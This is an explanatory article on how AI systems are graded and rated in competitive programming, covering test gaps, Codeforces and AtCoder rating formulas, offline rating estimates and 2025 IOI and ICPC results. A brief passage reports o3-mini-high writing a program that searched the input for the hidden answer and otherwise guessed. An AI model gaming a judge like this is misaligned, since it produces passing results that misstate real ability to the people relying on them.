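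The team counted a disagreement as an error only with further evidence. They took the expected output from eight accepted programs, required a validator to approve the input, and used brute-force programs to settle disputes. They began with 729 repeatable failures. They withdrew 125 after a wider vote among accepted programs favoured the suspect program's output, and another 15 that came from rounding differences.

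That left 589 wrong programs, or 2.9% of those audited, spread over 74 of the 106 problems. Most gave a wrong answer, and 44 crashed. Adding the results of four other agents raised the total to 906, or 4.4%. People reviewed a sample of 203 findings and overturned none. The true number could be higher, because the agents may have missed some mistakes and the audit didn't count slow programs.

The official tests were still the best single suite in the study. When the team reran the official tests on 26,682 programs that AtCoder had rejected, they caught 93.6%, compared with 91.9% to 93.2% for the agents' tests. The official figure is below 100% mostly because the team left out programs that failed only by running out of time. Random tests with the same limit of 50 inputs did about 11 percentage points worse than the official ones.

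Quan and colleagues make a stronger claim for official tests. They say their CodeElo benchmark, which submits programs to Codeforces, has "zero false positives", partly because problem setters often design the tests to defeat wrong solutions. Thousands of contestants also try their programs against those tests, and hackers look for further gaps. These are good reasons to trust the official judge over a reconstructed suite. But there are zero false positives only if the judge's verdict is correct by definition, and Xie's audit shows that an official verdict can be wrong.

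The audit's error rate doesn't necessarily apply to Codeforces, where hacks may close gaps in the tests that remain on AtCoder. But hackers mainly attack programs written by people. If AI systems make different mistakes, the tests may catch those less reliably, even after years of hacks.

Tests that miss wrong programs help human contestants too, so they don't necessarily favor an AI system. But a system that uses all 50 submissions the IOI allows on a problem has more chances to get a wrong program accepted than a contestant who submits three times.

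### Which tests produced the headline results?

| Grading arrangement | Main sources of error | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Official judge | Gaps or mistakes in the official tests | AlphaCode's Codeforces ranking; o1-ioi's 213 points at the 2024 IOI; CodeElo's ratings |
| Official tests on the developer's machines | The same errors, plus differences in speed or checkers | o3's estimated Codeforces rating of 2724 |
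| Reconstructed tests | Missing, invalid or undersized tests; missing checkers | AlphaCode's 34.2% on CodeContests |

A system that enters a live contest, as OpenAI's did at the 2026 AtCoder finals, normally submits to the same judge as the human contestants. For the 2024 IOI, OpenAI submitted o1-ioi's programs through a portal hosted by a member of the olympiad's technical committee.

Running official tests locally avoids most of the problems of reconstructing them, but a faster machine might accept a program that the official judge would reject as too slow. To guard against this, OpenAI compared its setup with the Codeforces judge and manually submitted solutions to the hardest problems to Codeforces. It also left out one contest that included an interactive problem, in which a program exchanges messages with the judge, because grading it was inconvenient.

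Quan and colleagues submit every program to Codeforces, which avoids differences in speed and checkers. This requires access to the site, whereas anyone with a reconstructed test suite can grade thousands of programs privately. Reconstructed tests are therefore useful for training and comparing models, but passing them is weak evidence that a system has solved a particular hard problem.

### What passing doesn't show

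Passing the tests doesn't prove that a program is correct. A problem setter can test a program on all 24 trees with five nodes, but there are far too many trees with 200,000 nodes for any judge to run. Showing that the program works on the untested trees requires an argument about its method, and contestants don't submit one.

Contest tests also don't show how a program handles inputs outside the stated limits, because the validator rejects them. The climbing program would never stop if it were given a tree in which node 5 was its own parent. This isn't a mistake in a contest, but software that receives data from the public has to handle such cases safely.

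The judge also doesn't assess whether other people could understand or maintain the code. OpenAI published a program by o1-ioi for the 2024 IOI problem *Message* that earned 79.64 of 100 points. The program searches for a safe column in which to send data. If it finds none, it reaches an empty branch with a comment that "our method has a problem", then continues and writes to a position before the start of a list. A human reviewer would probably have asked for a fix.

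## How is a contestant's rating computed?

Points from different contests aren't comparable. A contestant who solves four problems one week and three the next may have done better the second time, if the problems were harder. *An Elo-like System for Massive Multiplayer Competitions* (Ebtekar and Liu, 2021) gives the example of obstacle races, where every course is different and a result only ranks the people who ran that day. A rating system combines many such rankings into one number per person, and gives more credit for finishing ahead of strong opponents than for finishing ahead of weak ones.

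### From ratings to an expected rank

Codeforces adapted the Elo system, which comes from chess. As MikeMirzayanov explained in 2010, the ratings of two contestants, A and B, give the probability that A finishes ahead of B:

$$P(A \text{ ahead of } B) = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

If A and B have equal ratings, the probability is 1/2. If A's rating is 200 points higher, the exponent is −0.5 and the probability is 1/(1 + 0.316), or 0.76. If it is 400 points higher, the probability is 1/(1 + 0.1), or 0.91. Each further 400 points multiplies A's odds by ten.

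The number 400 is a convention. University at Buffalo's *Analyzing Cognitive Tendencies From Chess Data* (2024) links it to the US Chess Federation's existing player classes, each 200 points wide. Dividing the rating difference by 400 gives a player one class higher about a 75% chance of winning.

A contestant's rank is one more than the number of people who finish ahead. The expected rank is therefore one plus the sum of the probabilities that each other contestant finishes ahead:

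$$E_A = 1+\sum_{B\neq A}\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_A-R_B)/400}}$$

Suppose a contestant rated 1500 enters a round with 1,000 others.

| Opponents | Their rating | Chance that each finishes ahead | Expected number ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1900 | 0.909 | 272.7 |
| 400 | 1500 | 0.5 | 200 |
| 300 | 1100 | 0.091 | 27.3 |

The last column adds up to 500, which makes the expected rank 501.

A contestant's expected place depends on the gaps between the entrants' ratings as well as their order. A commenter on MikeMirzayanov's post imagined a contestant rated 3000 whose opponents are all rated 1000, and who can expect to come first. If the opponents are all rated 2999, the same contestant still has the highest rating but can expect to finish near the middle.

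### How a result changes the rating

Under the 2010 rules, contestants gained points if they finished above their expected rank and lost points if they finished below it. The further they finished from that rank, the more their rating changed. A correction kept the sum of the participants' ratings constant.

Codeforces published a revised procedure in 2015. If the contestant in the example finishes 125th, it works like this:

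1. Codeforces takes the geometric mean of the expected and actual ranks, √(501 × 125), which is about 250.
2. It finds the rating that would give an expected rank of 250 against the same opponents. Here that is about 1812.
3. It moves the contestant's rating halfway there, from 1500 to 1656.
4. It shifts every participant's change by the same amount so that the total doesn't rise, and makes a further deduction if the highest-rated participants have gained as a group.

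Only the ranking enters the calculation. Two contestants with the same rating and the same rank get the same change, whatever they scored.

A contestant rated about 2014 would have been expected to finish 125th. Ebtekar and Liu call this level the contestant's performance, and evaluators who estimate a model's rating from past contests use much the same calculation. The rating in the example rises by 156 points, less than a third of the way from 1500 to 2014. One lucky round therefore has a limited effect, and a contestant who has really improved needs several good rounds to show it. Quan and colleagues describe a simpler rule that moves the rating halfway to the performance, which would have added about 257 points.

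Before the correction in step 4, a good result also raises a rating more than an equally bad one lowers it. Finishing 877th, as far below the middle as 125th is above it, would lower the contestant's rating by only about 97 points, because the geometric mean of two numbers lies closer to the smaller one. Without a correction, ratings would tend to rise over time.

Ebtekar and Liu call Codeforces' adjustments ad hoc but say the system gives nobody a reason to lose on purpose. TopCoder, an older contest site, changes ratings faster for contestants with erratic results. A contestant there could do badly on purpose to become "volatile" and then win back more points than they had lost. Codeforces does not limit how far a single extreme result can move a rating, a safeguard that Ebtekar and Liu also consider important.

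On Codeforces, someone who registers for a round but submits nothing keeps the same rating. In a comment on MikeMirzayanov's post, a user described reading the problems first, working on a hard one, and submitting only if the solution seemed right. People who do this keep their bad rounds from counting, so their ratings end up too high.

### New accounts

A new contestant has no results, so the system starts from an assumed rating, which MikeMirzayanov changed in 2020. A new account starts at 1400 for calculations, but the site displays 0 and adds 1400 points to the displayed rating over the first six rounds, in steps of 500, 350, 250, 150, 100 and 50.

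For example, a newcomer who gains 100 points in the first round and 40 in the second has a displayed rating of 600 and then 990, while the calculations use 1500 and then 1540. After six rounds the two ratings are equal.

MikeMirzayanov wanted to keep beginners from seeing their rating fall from 1500 round after round, and to remove a reason for opening a new account. As a side effect, the displayed rating of someone with one or two rounds is weak evidence of their skill.

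### How a problem gets its rating

Codeforces also rates problems on the same scale. A contestant has a 50% chance of solving an equally rated problem during a round. For other ratings, the Elo formula gives the chance, with the problem as the opponent. Someone rated 200 points above the problem should solve it about 76% of the time.

Codeforces has not published its exact method for rating problems. A user posting as stas_sl described two ways to calculate a problem's rating. The first finds the rating that makes the observed pattern of successes and failures most probable. The second finds the rating at which the expected number of solvers matches the actual number. If 250 of the 1,000 opponents in the example solved a problem, the second method would rate it at about 1810.

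A problem's rating depends on who tried it. In 2020 MikeMirzayanov reported that the hardest problems in rounds for weaker contestants often had ratings that were too high. Strong contestants entered these rounds unofficially but didn't attempt those problems, and the system counted this as failure. After he changed the formulas, users reported new anomalies. One problem's rating dropped from 2800 to 1600, and he raised it to 2500 after complaints.

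Time pressure can also raise a problem's rating. Another problem came last in a set of seven, and nobody solved it during the contest. Its rating reached 3700, although about 130 people solved it later and one user thought it belonged below 2800. The rating may have fairly reflected how hard the problem was to solve during the contest, since contestants had to get through six others first, but it exaggerated how hard the problem was on its own.

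MikeMirzayanov has limited problem ratings to between 800 and 3500, and he doesn't consider them very reliable at either extreme. If nobody solves a problem, the results show only that it was too hard for those contestants in the time allowed.

### Titles and percentiles

Codeforces gives contestants titles according to their ratings. The last column of the table uses percentiles that Quan and colleagues compiled from public ratings in November 2024.

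| Title | Rating | Share of participants at or above the lower limit |
|---|---|---|
| Newbie | below 1200 | 100% |
| Pupil | 1200–1399 | 41% |
| Specialist | 1400–1599 | 23% |
| Expert | 1600–1899 | 10% |
| Candidate master | 1900–2099 | 3% |
| Master | 2100–2299 | 1–2% |
| International master and above | 2300 and above | under 1% |

A contestant's title depends only on their rating. Grandmasters start at 2400 and legendary grandmasters at 3000. The rating also determines which rounds count for a contestant. According to Quan and colleagues, Division 1 requires a rating of at least 1900, while Division 3 is for contestants rated 1600 or below.

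The median rating in the data was 1073, the 99th percentile was 2157 and the highest was 4009. These figures cover all participants, including people who tried the site once. About 14% of the ratings were at or below 437, which is roughly a newcomer's rating after one poor round, so many of these low ratings probably belong to people who never came back.

Leaving out inactive accounts can change a contestant's percentile considerably. If 100 of 1,000 accounts have a rating of at least 1600, a contestant at 1600 is at the 90th percentile. If 500 of the accounts rated below 1600 are inactive and are excluded, the same contestant is at the 80th percentile.

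The entrants in a single contest may be even stronger. According to Quan and colleagues' figures, about 3% of participants had the 1900 points needed for Division 1, and 1% had more than 2157. Someone rated 2157 is therefore ahead of 99% of all participants but only about two thirds of those eligible for Division 1. A claim that an AI system reached the 99th percentile means little unless the comparison group is specified.

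### AtCoder's two ratings

AtCoder keeps separate ratings for algorithm and heuristic contests. The algorithm rating is roughly a weighted average of a contestant's performances, in which each contest counts 0.9 times as much as the one after it. AtCoder then subtracts a correction that shrinks as the contestant enters more contests. The correction is 1,200 points after one contest, about 350 after five, 160 after ten and 46 after twenty, based on the constants in merom686's unofficial script *AtCoderDetailedRating*. AtCoder advised early on that a rating needs at least ten contests to be accurate.

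The heuristic rating gives the most weight to a contestant's best results. siman-man's unofficial code, *AHC rating calculation* (2023), turns each performance into 100 values. The first is the performance itself, the second is about 502 points lower, and the rest keep falling. The code then pools the values from all of a contestant's contests, sorts them from highest to lowest, and averages the top 100 with weights that drop by about 17% at each place.

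A contestant with a single performance of 2000 gets a rating of 1000 under this formula, and a second performance of 2000 raises it to about 1370. A bad result can't lower this rating because it only adds values to the pool, whereas an algorithm rating falls after a bad contest.

AtCoder changed its rating formula for heuristic contests in 2025. According to AtCoder's *AHC's New Rating System*, performances now lose value as time passes. AtCoder gave short contests half the weight of long ones because it planned twelve short contests and only six long ones that year, and the short ones would otherwise have dominated the ratings.

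### Why ratings from different sites aren't comparable

Codeforces's formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 1,000 points to every contestant and every problem would leave all its predictions unchanged. A rating of 2400 therefore doesn't mean that someone can solve a particular set of problems, unlike a time of ten seconds for 100 meters, which means the same thing on any track.

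The scale can also shift as the population changes. A newcomer who starts at 1400 but plays at a 900 level will lose points over the first rounds. If the rating rule keeps the total constant, those points go to other contestants, whose ratings rise without their skill improving. MikeMirzayanov gave this as one reason for lowering the starting rating from 1500 to 1400.

In chess, by contrast, the number of players rated 2700 or more fell from over 50 before the pandemic to 31, according to course notes from the University at Buffalo, which suggest rating deflation as a possible cause. Ratings alone can't show whether the players got worse or the same skill now earns a lower rating.

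Ratings are even harder to compare between sites because each site rates a separate population. A Codeforces user who compared several sites in 2020 put AtCoder's median rating at 165, far below the 1073 that Quan and colleagues found on Codeforces four years later. AtCoder's correction for newcomers may explain part of the gap, as may differences in who competes and which accounts each figure includes. The gap therefore doesn't show that the typical AtCoder contestant is a weaker programmer.

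The Codeforces scale also differs from the chess scale. According to the University at Buffalo notes, only 13 people have ever had a chess rating of 2800 or more, while chess engines exceed 3600. On Codeforces, 2800 is below the threshold for a legendary grandmaster. A 400-point lead in chess means an expected score of about 0.91 per game, with a draw counting as half, but on Codeforces it means a chance of about 0.91 of placing higher in a round.

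Converting an AtCoder rating into a Codeforces one would require results from people who compete on both sites. The conversion would be least certain at the top of the scale, where few people compete on both.

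## How can a model be rated without competing live?

OpenAI reported a Codeforces rating of 2719 for its model o4-mini. Zheng and colleagues rated the same model 2116 at its highest reasoning setting, and Yang and colleagues rated it 2266. A contestant rated 2719 should finish ahead of one rated 2116 about 97% of the time.

None of the three ratings comes from live competition. Codeforces restricts AI use in its rounds, as Quan and colleagues note, so evaluators run models on past contests and estimate the rating those results would have earned. They have to decide which contests to use, how many attempts to allow, how to account for time, and how to convert results into a rating. Any of these choices can move the estimate by hundreds of points.

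### Three estimators

| | OpenAI | CodeElo | LiveCodeBench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems | 12 rounds, December 2023 to August 2024 | 54 rounds, May to November 2024, none from Division 1 | 584 problems collected up to April 2025; ratings use those from Codeforces |
| Attempts per problem | 10 | 8 | 1 |
| Grading | Full official tests on OpenAI's machines | Codeforces's own judge | Full contest tests |
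| Time | Model gets the median score of people who solved the problem with as many failed attempts | Model answers in the first minute | Ignored |
| Rating | Makes the model's ranks most probable | Average of the ratings that match its rank in each round | Makes its solved and failed problems most probable, with a prior |

OpenAI and Quan's team both simulate a model's participation in a contest by inserting its score into the human standings. DeepMind's AlphaCode 2 had earlier reached the 85th percentile on Codeforces, according to *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*.

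For each round, CodeElo solves the expected-rank equation for the model's rating. This is the rating at which the number of people expected to finish ahead of the model equals its rank.

OpenAI treats each person in the standings as an opponent whom the model either beat or lost to, and finds the rating that makes those results most probable. For a single contest, this gives almost the same rating as CodeElo's equation, but the two methods can differ when they combine several contests.

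Suppose a model enters two contests, each with 1,000 opponents: 300 rated 1900, 400 rated 1500 and 300 rated 1100. It finishes 10th in one and 500th in the other. CodeElo's equation gives ratings of about 2510 and 1500, which average 2005. From its description, OpenAI seems to fit one rating to all the contests together, giving each equal weight. That rating would have to predict an average of 254 people ahead of the model, which makes it about 1805, or 200 points below CodeElo's average.

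Quan and colleagues found that most models' ratings had a standard deviation of 300 to 500 points across contests.

### A worked estimate

LiveCodeBench Pro doesn't use the standings. It applies the Elo formula to each problem, with the problem as the model's opponent.

Suppose a model solves problems rated 800, 1400, 1900 and 2400 but fails those rated 2900 and 3500. For any proposed rating, the probability of this result is the product of the chances of the four successes and the two failures. The maximum-likelihood rating is the one that makes this probability highest. By calculus, it is the rating at which the model's chances of solving each of the six problems add up to four, the number it solved.

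At a rating of 2650, the chances of solving the six problems are 1.00, 1.00, 0.99, 0.81, 0.19 and 0.01, which add up to 4, the number the model solved. The estimated rating is therefore about 2650. If extra attempts let the model solve the 2900 problem too, the chances must add up to 5, and the estimate rises to about 3200. One more solved problem adds about 550 points because the estimate depends on only six problems. The estimate's standard error is about 300 points.

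If the model solves all six, the formula has no finite answer, since a higher rating always makes a perfect result more probable. Zheng and colleagues avoid this by adding a Gaussian prior, a bell-shaped assumption about which ratings are plausible before seeing any results. The estimate then solves

$$\frac{\ln 10}{400}\left(S-\sum_i \pi_i(r)\right)=\frac{r-\mu}{\sigma^2}$$

where *S* is the number of problems solved, *π_i*(*r*) is the chance that a model rated *r* solves problem *i*, and *μ* and *σ* are the prior's mean and standard deviation. The table uses a mean of 1500 and a standard deviation of 500 as an illustration.

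| Problems solved | Maximum likelihood | With the prior |
|---|---|---|
| 1400, 1900, 2400 | 2150 | 1980 |
| 800, 1400, 1900, 2400 | 2650 | 2350 |
| 800, 1400, 1900, 2400, 2900 | 3200 | 2730 |
| All six | no finite value | 3120 |

The prior pulls every estimate towards 1500, but it has less effect when there is more evidence. If the model had the same results on each of ten such sets, 60 problems in all, the estimate in the second row would be about 2610.

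In the first row, a model that solves the problem rated 2400 but fails the one rated 800, perhaps because of a typing error, loses 500 points without the prior.

Both estimates depend on how many problems the model solved, but not on which ones. Two models that attempt the same set and solve the same number get the same rating, even if one solved harder problems. Zheng and colleagues say their method favors a model that solves fewer but harder problems over one with the same pass rate on easier ones, but this holds only when the models attempt different sets.

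The method is useful for comparing topics of different difficulty. At its highest setting, o4-mini solved 75% of problems on two pointers, a standard technique for scanning lists, but only 37% of those on segment trees, a more advanced data structure. The segment-tree problems were harder, with an average rating of 2629 against 1777, so the model's estimated rating was higher on segment trees (2495) than on two pointers (1923).

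### Attempts and ranking

OpenAI tested o3 on 102 problems. For each one, it generated 1,162 programs with o3, ranked them with a learned scoring function, and allowed ten submissions. OpenAI published the results for all the problems, and they show how much o3's rating depended on this selection.

On problem 1916E, rated 2300, only six of the 1,162 programs were correct. Ten random picks would include one of them about 5% of the time, but the ranking put a correct program first, so o3 solved the problem on its first submission. The ranking failed on problem 2002F2, where seven programs were correct but none was among the ten submitted.

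Ten random picks would have failed more often than not on 11 of the problems o3 solved. On average, they would have solved about two of those 11.

The same results give a rough estimate of how much the extra attempts and the ranking added to the rating. The table shows the ratings calculated from the published results with the maximum-likelihood formula, without a prior.

| Programs submitted per problem | Problems solved, out of 102 | Estimated rating |
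|---|---|---|
| One at random | 45.6 on average | 2110 |
| Ten at random | 61.8 on average | 2530 |
| Up to ten, chosen by ranking | 73 | 2830 |

The last estimate is about 100 points above OpenAI's 2724, which also accounts for failed attempts and time. The two methods therefore agree fairly well on the same results. But o3's estimated rating is about 700 points higher with ten chosen programs than with one random program, although the model is the same.

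Selecting which programs to submit also raised the rating in OpenAI's earlier results. The version of o1 trained for the 2024 olympiad, o1-ioi, was rated 1807. Rejecting programs that failed the public examples raised its rating to 2092, and the full selection procedure raised it to 2214. The ordinary o1 was rated 1673, and GPT-4o was rated 808.

Zheng and colleagues looked into why their rating for o4-mini was so far below OpenAI's. The model's rating at its medium reasoning setting rose from 1793 with one attempt to 2334 with ten. They suspect that most of the remaining gap of about 400 points comes from tools, because OpenAI let the model run code and they did not. A model with tools can compile its program, try the examples and compare a fast solution's output with a slow one's.

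That explanation is plausible but untested. Yang and colleagues gave their model, Nemotron-Cascade 2, a tool for running Python, and its rating rose only from 2320 to 2345. Another model might benefit more. But ranking could also explain much of the gap if OpenAI used it for o4-mini, since it added about 300 points to the estimate for o3.

### Counting time

Codeforces awards fewer points for later solutions, so a simulation that ranks a model by score needs a rule for how time affects the model's points. Suppose a two-hour round under the default rules has five problems, worth 500, 1000, 1500, 2000 and 2500 points. A person who solves the first four at minutes 5, 20, 50 and 90 earns 3890 points. CodeElo assumes no time penalty for the model, so a model that solves the same four on the first attempt earns the full 5000. If the person also solves the fifth problem at minute 115, their total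 rises to 5240, only 240 more than the model's.

Quan and colleagues justify this by pointing out that models answer much faster than people. Zheng and colleagues call such an assumption unrealistic and estimate that it adds 200 to 300 points to a rating.

OpenAI's rule removes most of this advantage by giving o3 the typical human score for each problem it solved. In the example, that would be close to 3890 for the first four problems. OpenAI says o3's rating would have been higher if the scores had used its actual thinking time, with enough processors to generate all the programs at once.

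LiveCodeBench Pro leaves time out of its formula, but time still affects the comparison. The problem ratings come from people who had to divide limited contest time among several problems, while the model attempts each problem separately, without that pressure. On the other hand, the model gets one attempt and can't compile its program, whereas people can test their code and resubmit.

### Choosing the contests

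If ratings worked perfectly, a model would get about the same rating from easy and hard contests, but Quan and colleagues found large differences. OpenAI's o1-mini was rated 1578 overall, but 1906 in Division 3 rounds, which are for weaker contestants, and 1197 in combined rounds open to everyone. Its overall rating therefore depends on the mix of contests, which included 33 Division 2 rounds. The team left out Division 1 rounds because most of the models struggled with even the easiest problems in them.

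OpenAI describes its test set as Division 1 contests, but eight of the twelve were combined or global rounds, which also include easy problems and draw weaker contestants. Zheng and colleagues rated o4-mini at 2040 in Division 1 and 1840 in combined rounds, so including combined rounds doesn't necessarily raise a model's rating.

Averaging a model's rating over more contests reduces the effect of chance. Quan and colleagues report that averaging over 54 rounds reduced the standard deviation to about 50 points. With the same variation between rounds, an average over twelve rounds would have a standard deviation of about 90 to 145 points. The figure for o3 could be lower. Quan's team attributes much of the variation to weak models, which solve so few problems that solving one more changes their rating a lot.

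OpenAI checked that its method reproduced the known ratings of human contestants. It also compared o3 directly with contestants who had entered at least eight of the twelve contests. By both rating and share of problems solved, o3 would have been among the top 200 active contestants worldwide. The best contestants solved more than 85% of the problems in the contests they entered, while o3 solved 72% of the full set.

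OpenAI calculates its models' percentiles among active contestants only, which puts GPT-4o's rating of 808 at the 11th percentile. In Quan's table, which covers all participants, the same rating would be at about the 31st.

### Contamination and cut-off dates

Contamination can raise an estimated rating considerably. In the worked example, a model that had memorized the solution to the problem rated 2900 from its training data would gain about 550 points.

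The usual safeguard is to choose contests held after the model's training cut-off, the date of its most recent training data. OpenAI did this for o3 and also searched for test problems that closely resembled text in the training data. During training, OpenAI tracked the model's progress on a separate set of mainly Division 2 problems. It built the final test set only after o3 had done very well on that set.

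Cut-off dates aren't always available. Zheng and colleagues couldn't find one for several models, including DeepSeek R1, so they checked that the models were released before the problems. A cut-off date also doesn't stop a model from finding solutions online if it can search the web during the test. Zheng's team therefore collected problems while contests were running, before solutions appeared online, and tested the models without tools. But later models may have trained on the same problems, so a fixed test set becomes less reliable over time.

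A model's rating can change over time for several reasons, and the ratings alone can't show which one applies. Zheng and colleagues found that o4-mini fell from a peak above 2300 to about 1900 on more recent contests, and that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro lost nearly 600 points. They suggest that problem setters may have started choosing tasks that are hard for models, to discourage cheating, or that the style of contests changed. The same pattern would appear if the models had been trained on the older problems.

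### What the medallists found in failed programs

A single rating also doesn't show which kinds of problem a model can solve. Medallists from international contests on Zheng's team labelled the problems by the skills required. Models did best on problems where they could combine standard techniques or follow a systematic derivation. Most models' ratings were below 1500 on problems that depend on a short, unexpected insight, as many game-theory puzzles do. People's results varied less between topics.

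The medallists also examined 125 failed submissions by OpenAI's o3-mini and 125 by people with similar ratings. The model made 34 more errors in the logic of its algorithms, but 25 fewer in turning an idea into code. It also submitted 45 more programs that failed the examples in the problem statement, partly because it couldn't run its programs before submitting them.

Interactive problems, in which the program must exchange messages with the judge, caused particular trouble. On one, o3-mini-high wrote a program that looked for the hidden answer in the input, where it would appear only in a special testing mode, and printed a guess if it wasn't there.

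Extra attempts helped most in several of the weak areas, including game theory and problems with many separate cases. Zheng and colleagues suggest that a model can sometimes solve these by guessing a pattern, so more attempts give it more chances to guess correctly. A higher rating from ten attempts may therefore reflect more guesses as well as better reasoning.

In Zheng's 2025 tests, the best model solved 53.5% of the medium problems (rated above 2000 and up to 3000), and no model solved any of the hard ones (rated above 3000). Yang and colleagues published newer results in 2026, using problems from two periods of 2025.

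| Model | Medium, early 2025 | Hard, early 2025 | Medium, mid-2025 | Hard, mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, highest setting | 51.7% | 0% | 29.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 70.0% | 5.9% | 45.6% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5.2, high setting | 75.0% | 5.9% | 59.6% | 23.1% |

The newer models did much better than o4-mini on the same problems, and they solved some of the hard ones. But the hard sets were probably small. A score of 23.1% would fit three problems solved out of 13, so solving one more or one fewer would change the score by about eight points.

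### Ratings published in 2026

Yang and colleagues also estimated Codeforces ratings by simulating participation in 40 Division 1 and Division 2 rounds from January to July 2025. They put GPT-5.2 at 2590, Gemini 3 Pro at 2440 and o4-mini at 2266. GPT-5.2's rating is below the 2724 that OpenAI had reported for the much older o3, but the two ratings come from different contests and procedures, so they don't show that o3 was better.

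Some of the models in that comparison are newer than the contests. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, for example, came out in February 2026, at least six months after the last round, so its developers could have trained it on the contest problems.

Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Solvita*, report much higher ratings for a system of the same name built around an existing language model. Separate agents plan a solution, write and repair the program, build tests, and try to make the program fail, drawing on a memory of earlier problems. The team ran the system with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on 12 Codeforces rounds containing 76 problems in total. It had to finish each round in one session within the official time limit.

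The team inserted each version into the official standings and converted its rank into a rating, following CodeElo. All three versions reached at least 3000, the threshold for a legendary grandmaster, while the same models without Solvita reached 2700 to 2850. The difference suggests the surrounding system helps, but the ratings are doubtful for two reasons.

The first problem is contamination. Li and colleagues say the contests, Rounds 952 to 963, took place after the models' training cut-offs. But OpenAI's records place Round 942 in April 2024 and Round 969 in August 2024, so the contests took place between those months. Zheng and colleagues list a cut-off of October 2024 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an earlier Anthropic model, so it would be surprising if the training data for Claude Opus 4.6 stopped before the summer of 2024. The Solvita team also chose only rounds with published explanations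 of the solutions, which a model might have seen in training.

The second problem is that some of the contests were Division 2 rounds, whose rated entrants have ratings of at most about 2100. Suppose the standings contain 500 people rated 2000, and everyone else is far weaker. CodeElo's equation gives a rating of about 3080 for first place, 2960 for second and 2800 for fifth. A model can therefore reach 3000 by beating people rated 1,000 points lower, without facing any legendary grandmasters. Near the top, a difference of one or two places decides whether it reaches 3000.

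## What have AI systems achieved at the IOI and ICPC?

Running a system during a live contest avoids several weaknesses of an estimated rating. The problems are new, the contest's own judge can grade the programs, and humans attempt the same problems on the same days. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and NVIDIA have each tested a system this way at an IOI or an ICPC final. Their results differ in how the systems compared with the best humans and in how much outsiders could check.

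### Sixth place at the 2025 IOI

The 2025 IOI had 330 contestants from 84 countries. OpenAI entered a system in an online track, under the same time and submission limits as the contestants. OpenAI's Sheryl Hsu said the system beat every other AI entrant and all but five of the human contestants, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International* (2025).

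The system was an ensemble of general-purpose reasoning models. The strongest of them had already reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and OpenAI used it at the IOI without further training. Another model and a simple heuristic chose which programs to submit. A year earlier o1-ioi, with its special training and long pipeline, had just missed a bronze medal.

Wizwand's *Competitive Programming on IOI 2025*, a page of benchmark results, gives the system's score as 533.29. This fits the claimed rank, because the sixth-place contestant scored 526.41, according to the official IOI records in *Rain Jiang*. The table compares the system and this contestant with the winner, Hengxi Liu, on the six tasks.

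| | S | T | W | F | M | O | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hengxi Liu (1st) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 91.23 | 100 | 591.23 |
| OpenAI's system | 100 | 75.29 | 93 | 100 | 65 | 100 | 533.29 |
| Rain Jiang (6th) | 100 | 75.41 | 86 | 100 | 65 | 100 | 526.41 |

The system and Jiang lost similar numbers of points on the same three tasks. Liu lost points on only one task and finished 58 points ahead of the system.

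### Twelve out of twelve at the 2025 ICPC finals

The ICPC World Finals took place in Baku on 4 September 2025, with 139 teams and twelve problems. The winning team, from St. Petersburg State University, solved eleven. OpenAI's system solved all twelve, and a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved ten.

OpenAI again used general-purpose models not trained for the contest. GPT-5 and an unreleased experimental model both wrote programs, and the experimental model chose which to submit. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI's Mostafa Rohaninejad said that the system solved eleven problems on its first submission and the hardest on its ninth. The models could compile and test their programs but had no internet access. Rohaninejad also said that the system had no "bespoke test-time harness", but it still selected from several programs. His statement doesn't include how many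 programs the models wrote.

*Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* (Lin and Cheng, 2025) describes a system in which several Gemini agents propose solutions, run code and tests, and then improve their programs using all the agents' attempts. The system solved eight problems within 45 minutes and two more within three hours. The St. Petersburg team had solved four problems after 45 minutes.

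Google puts Gemini's total time at 677 minutes, which would have placed it second. The University of Tokyo, the top team among those that solved ten problems, needed 1,116. Gemini would still place second if Google's figure left out the penalties for rejected submissions and Gemini's ten-minute late start. A commenter on a Codeforces post by jonathanirvings counted 17 Gemini submissions for the ten problems, so at most seven were rejected, adding at most 140 penalty minutes. The late start would add ten minutes per problem, or 100 in all, bringing the total to at most 917.

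### Which problem took nine submissions?

OpenAI's statement referred to "the hardest problem" without naming it. The final scoreboard published by ICPC (2025) lists only the university teams, so it shows which problems were hardest for people but not OpenAI's attempts.

| Problem | Submissions by all teams | Teams that solved it | First solved at minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 4 | 0 | never |
| G | 31 | 2 | 270 |
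| B | 72 | 8 | 53 |
| E | 74 | 20 | 113 |

GPT-5 failed on only one problem, the one that took nine submissions. Comments on the Codeforces post suggest that this was not problem C, though C looks like the obvious candidate. One user wondered whether the public version of GPT-5 could really solve C "as OpenAI claims". If it did solve C, it must have failed on a different problem. A second user found it suspicious that the system had solved C before L, one of the two problems that 138 teams solved. Someone replied that the system could have worked on all the problems in parallel.

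Judging from human results and forum comments, the problem that gave OpenAI's system the most trouble was most likely G. The National University of Singapore solved G on its first submission, and St. Petersburg solved it on its third, two minutes before the end. If so, both student teams needed fewer submissions than OpenAI's system to solve it.

Accounts also differ on the number of attempts. OpenAI's Ahmed El-Kishky said in an interview that the experimental model solved the last problem on its second attempt (Crouse, 2025, *How OpenAI Trained for Its Big Coding Victory*). Both numbers could be right if the first seven submissions were GPT-5's programs, but neither account includes that detail.

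### The problem no team solved

Both companies' systems solved Problem C (SiliconANGLE, 2025), and Gemini did so within the first half hour. In the problem, a network of ducts carries liquid to a set of reservoirs, and the solver must find the duct settings that fill all the reservoirs soonest. Each duct can be open, closed or partly open, so there are infinitely many settings. Lin and Cheng outline Gemini's solution, and a small invented example shows how it works.

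Suppose liquid can leave its source through two ducts, each of which branches to supply both reservoirs, A and B. If all the liquid takes the first duct, A fills by 7% a minute and B by 1%. If it all takes the second, A fills by 3% a minute and B by 7%. Filling both reservoirs takes 100 minutes with the first duct alone and about 33 with the second alone. Sending 40% of the liquid through the first duct and 60% through the second fills both reservoirs by 4.6% a minute, so they are full after about 22 minutes.

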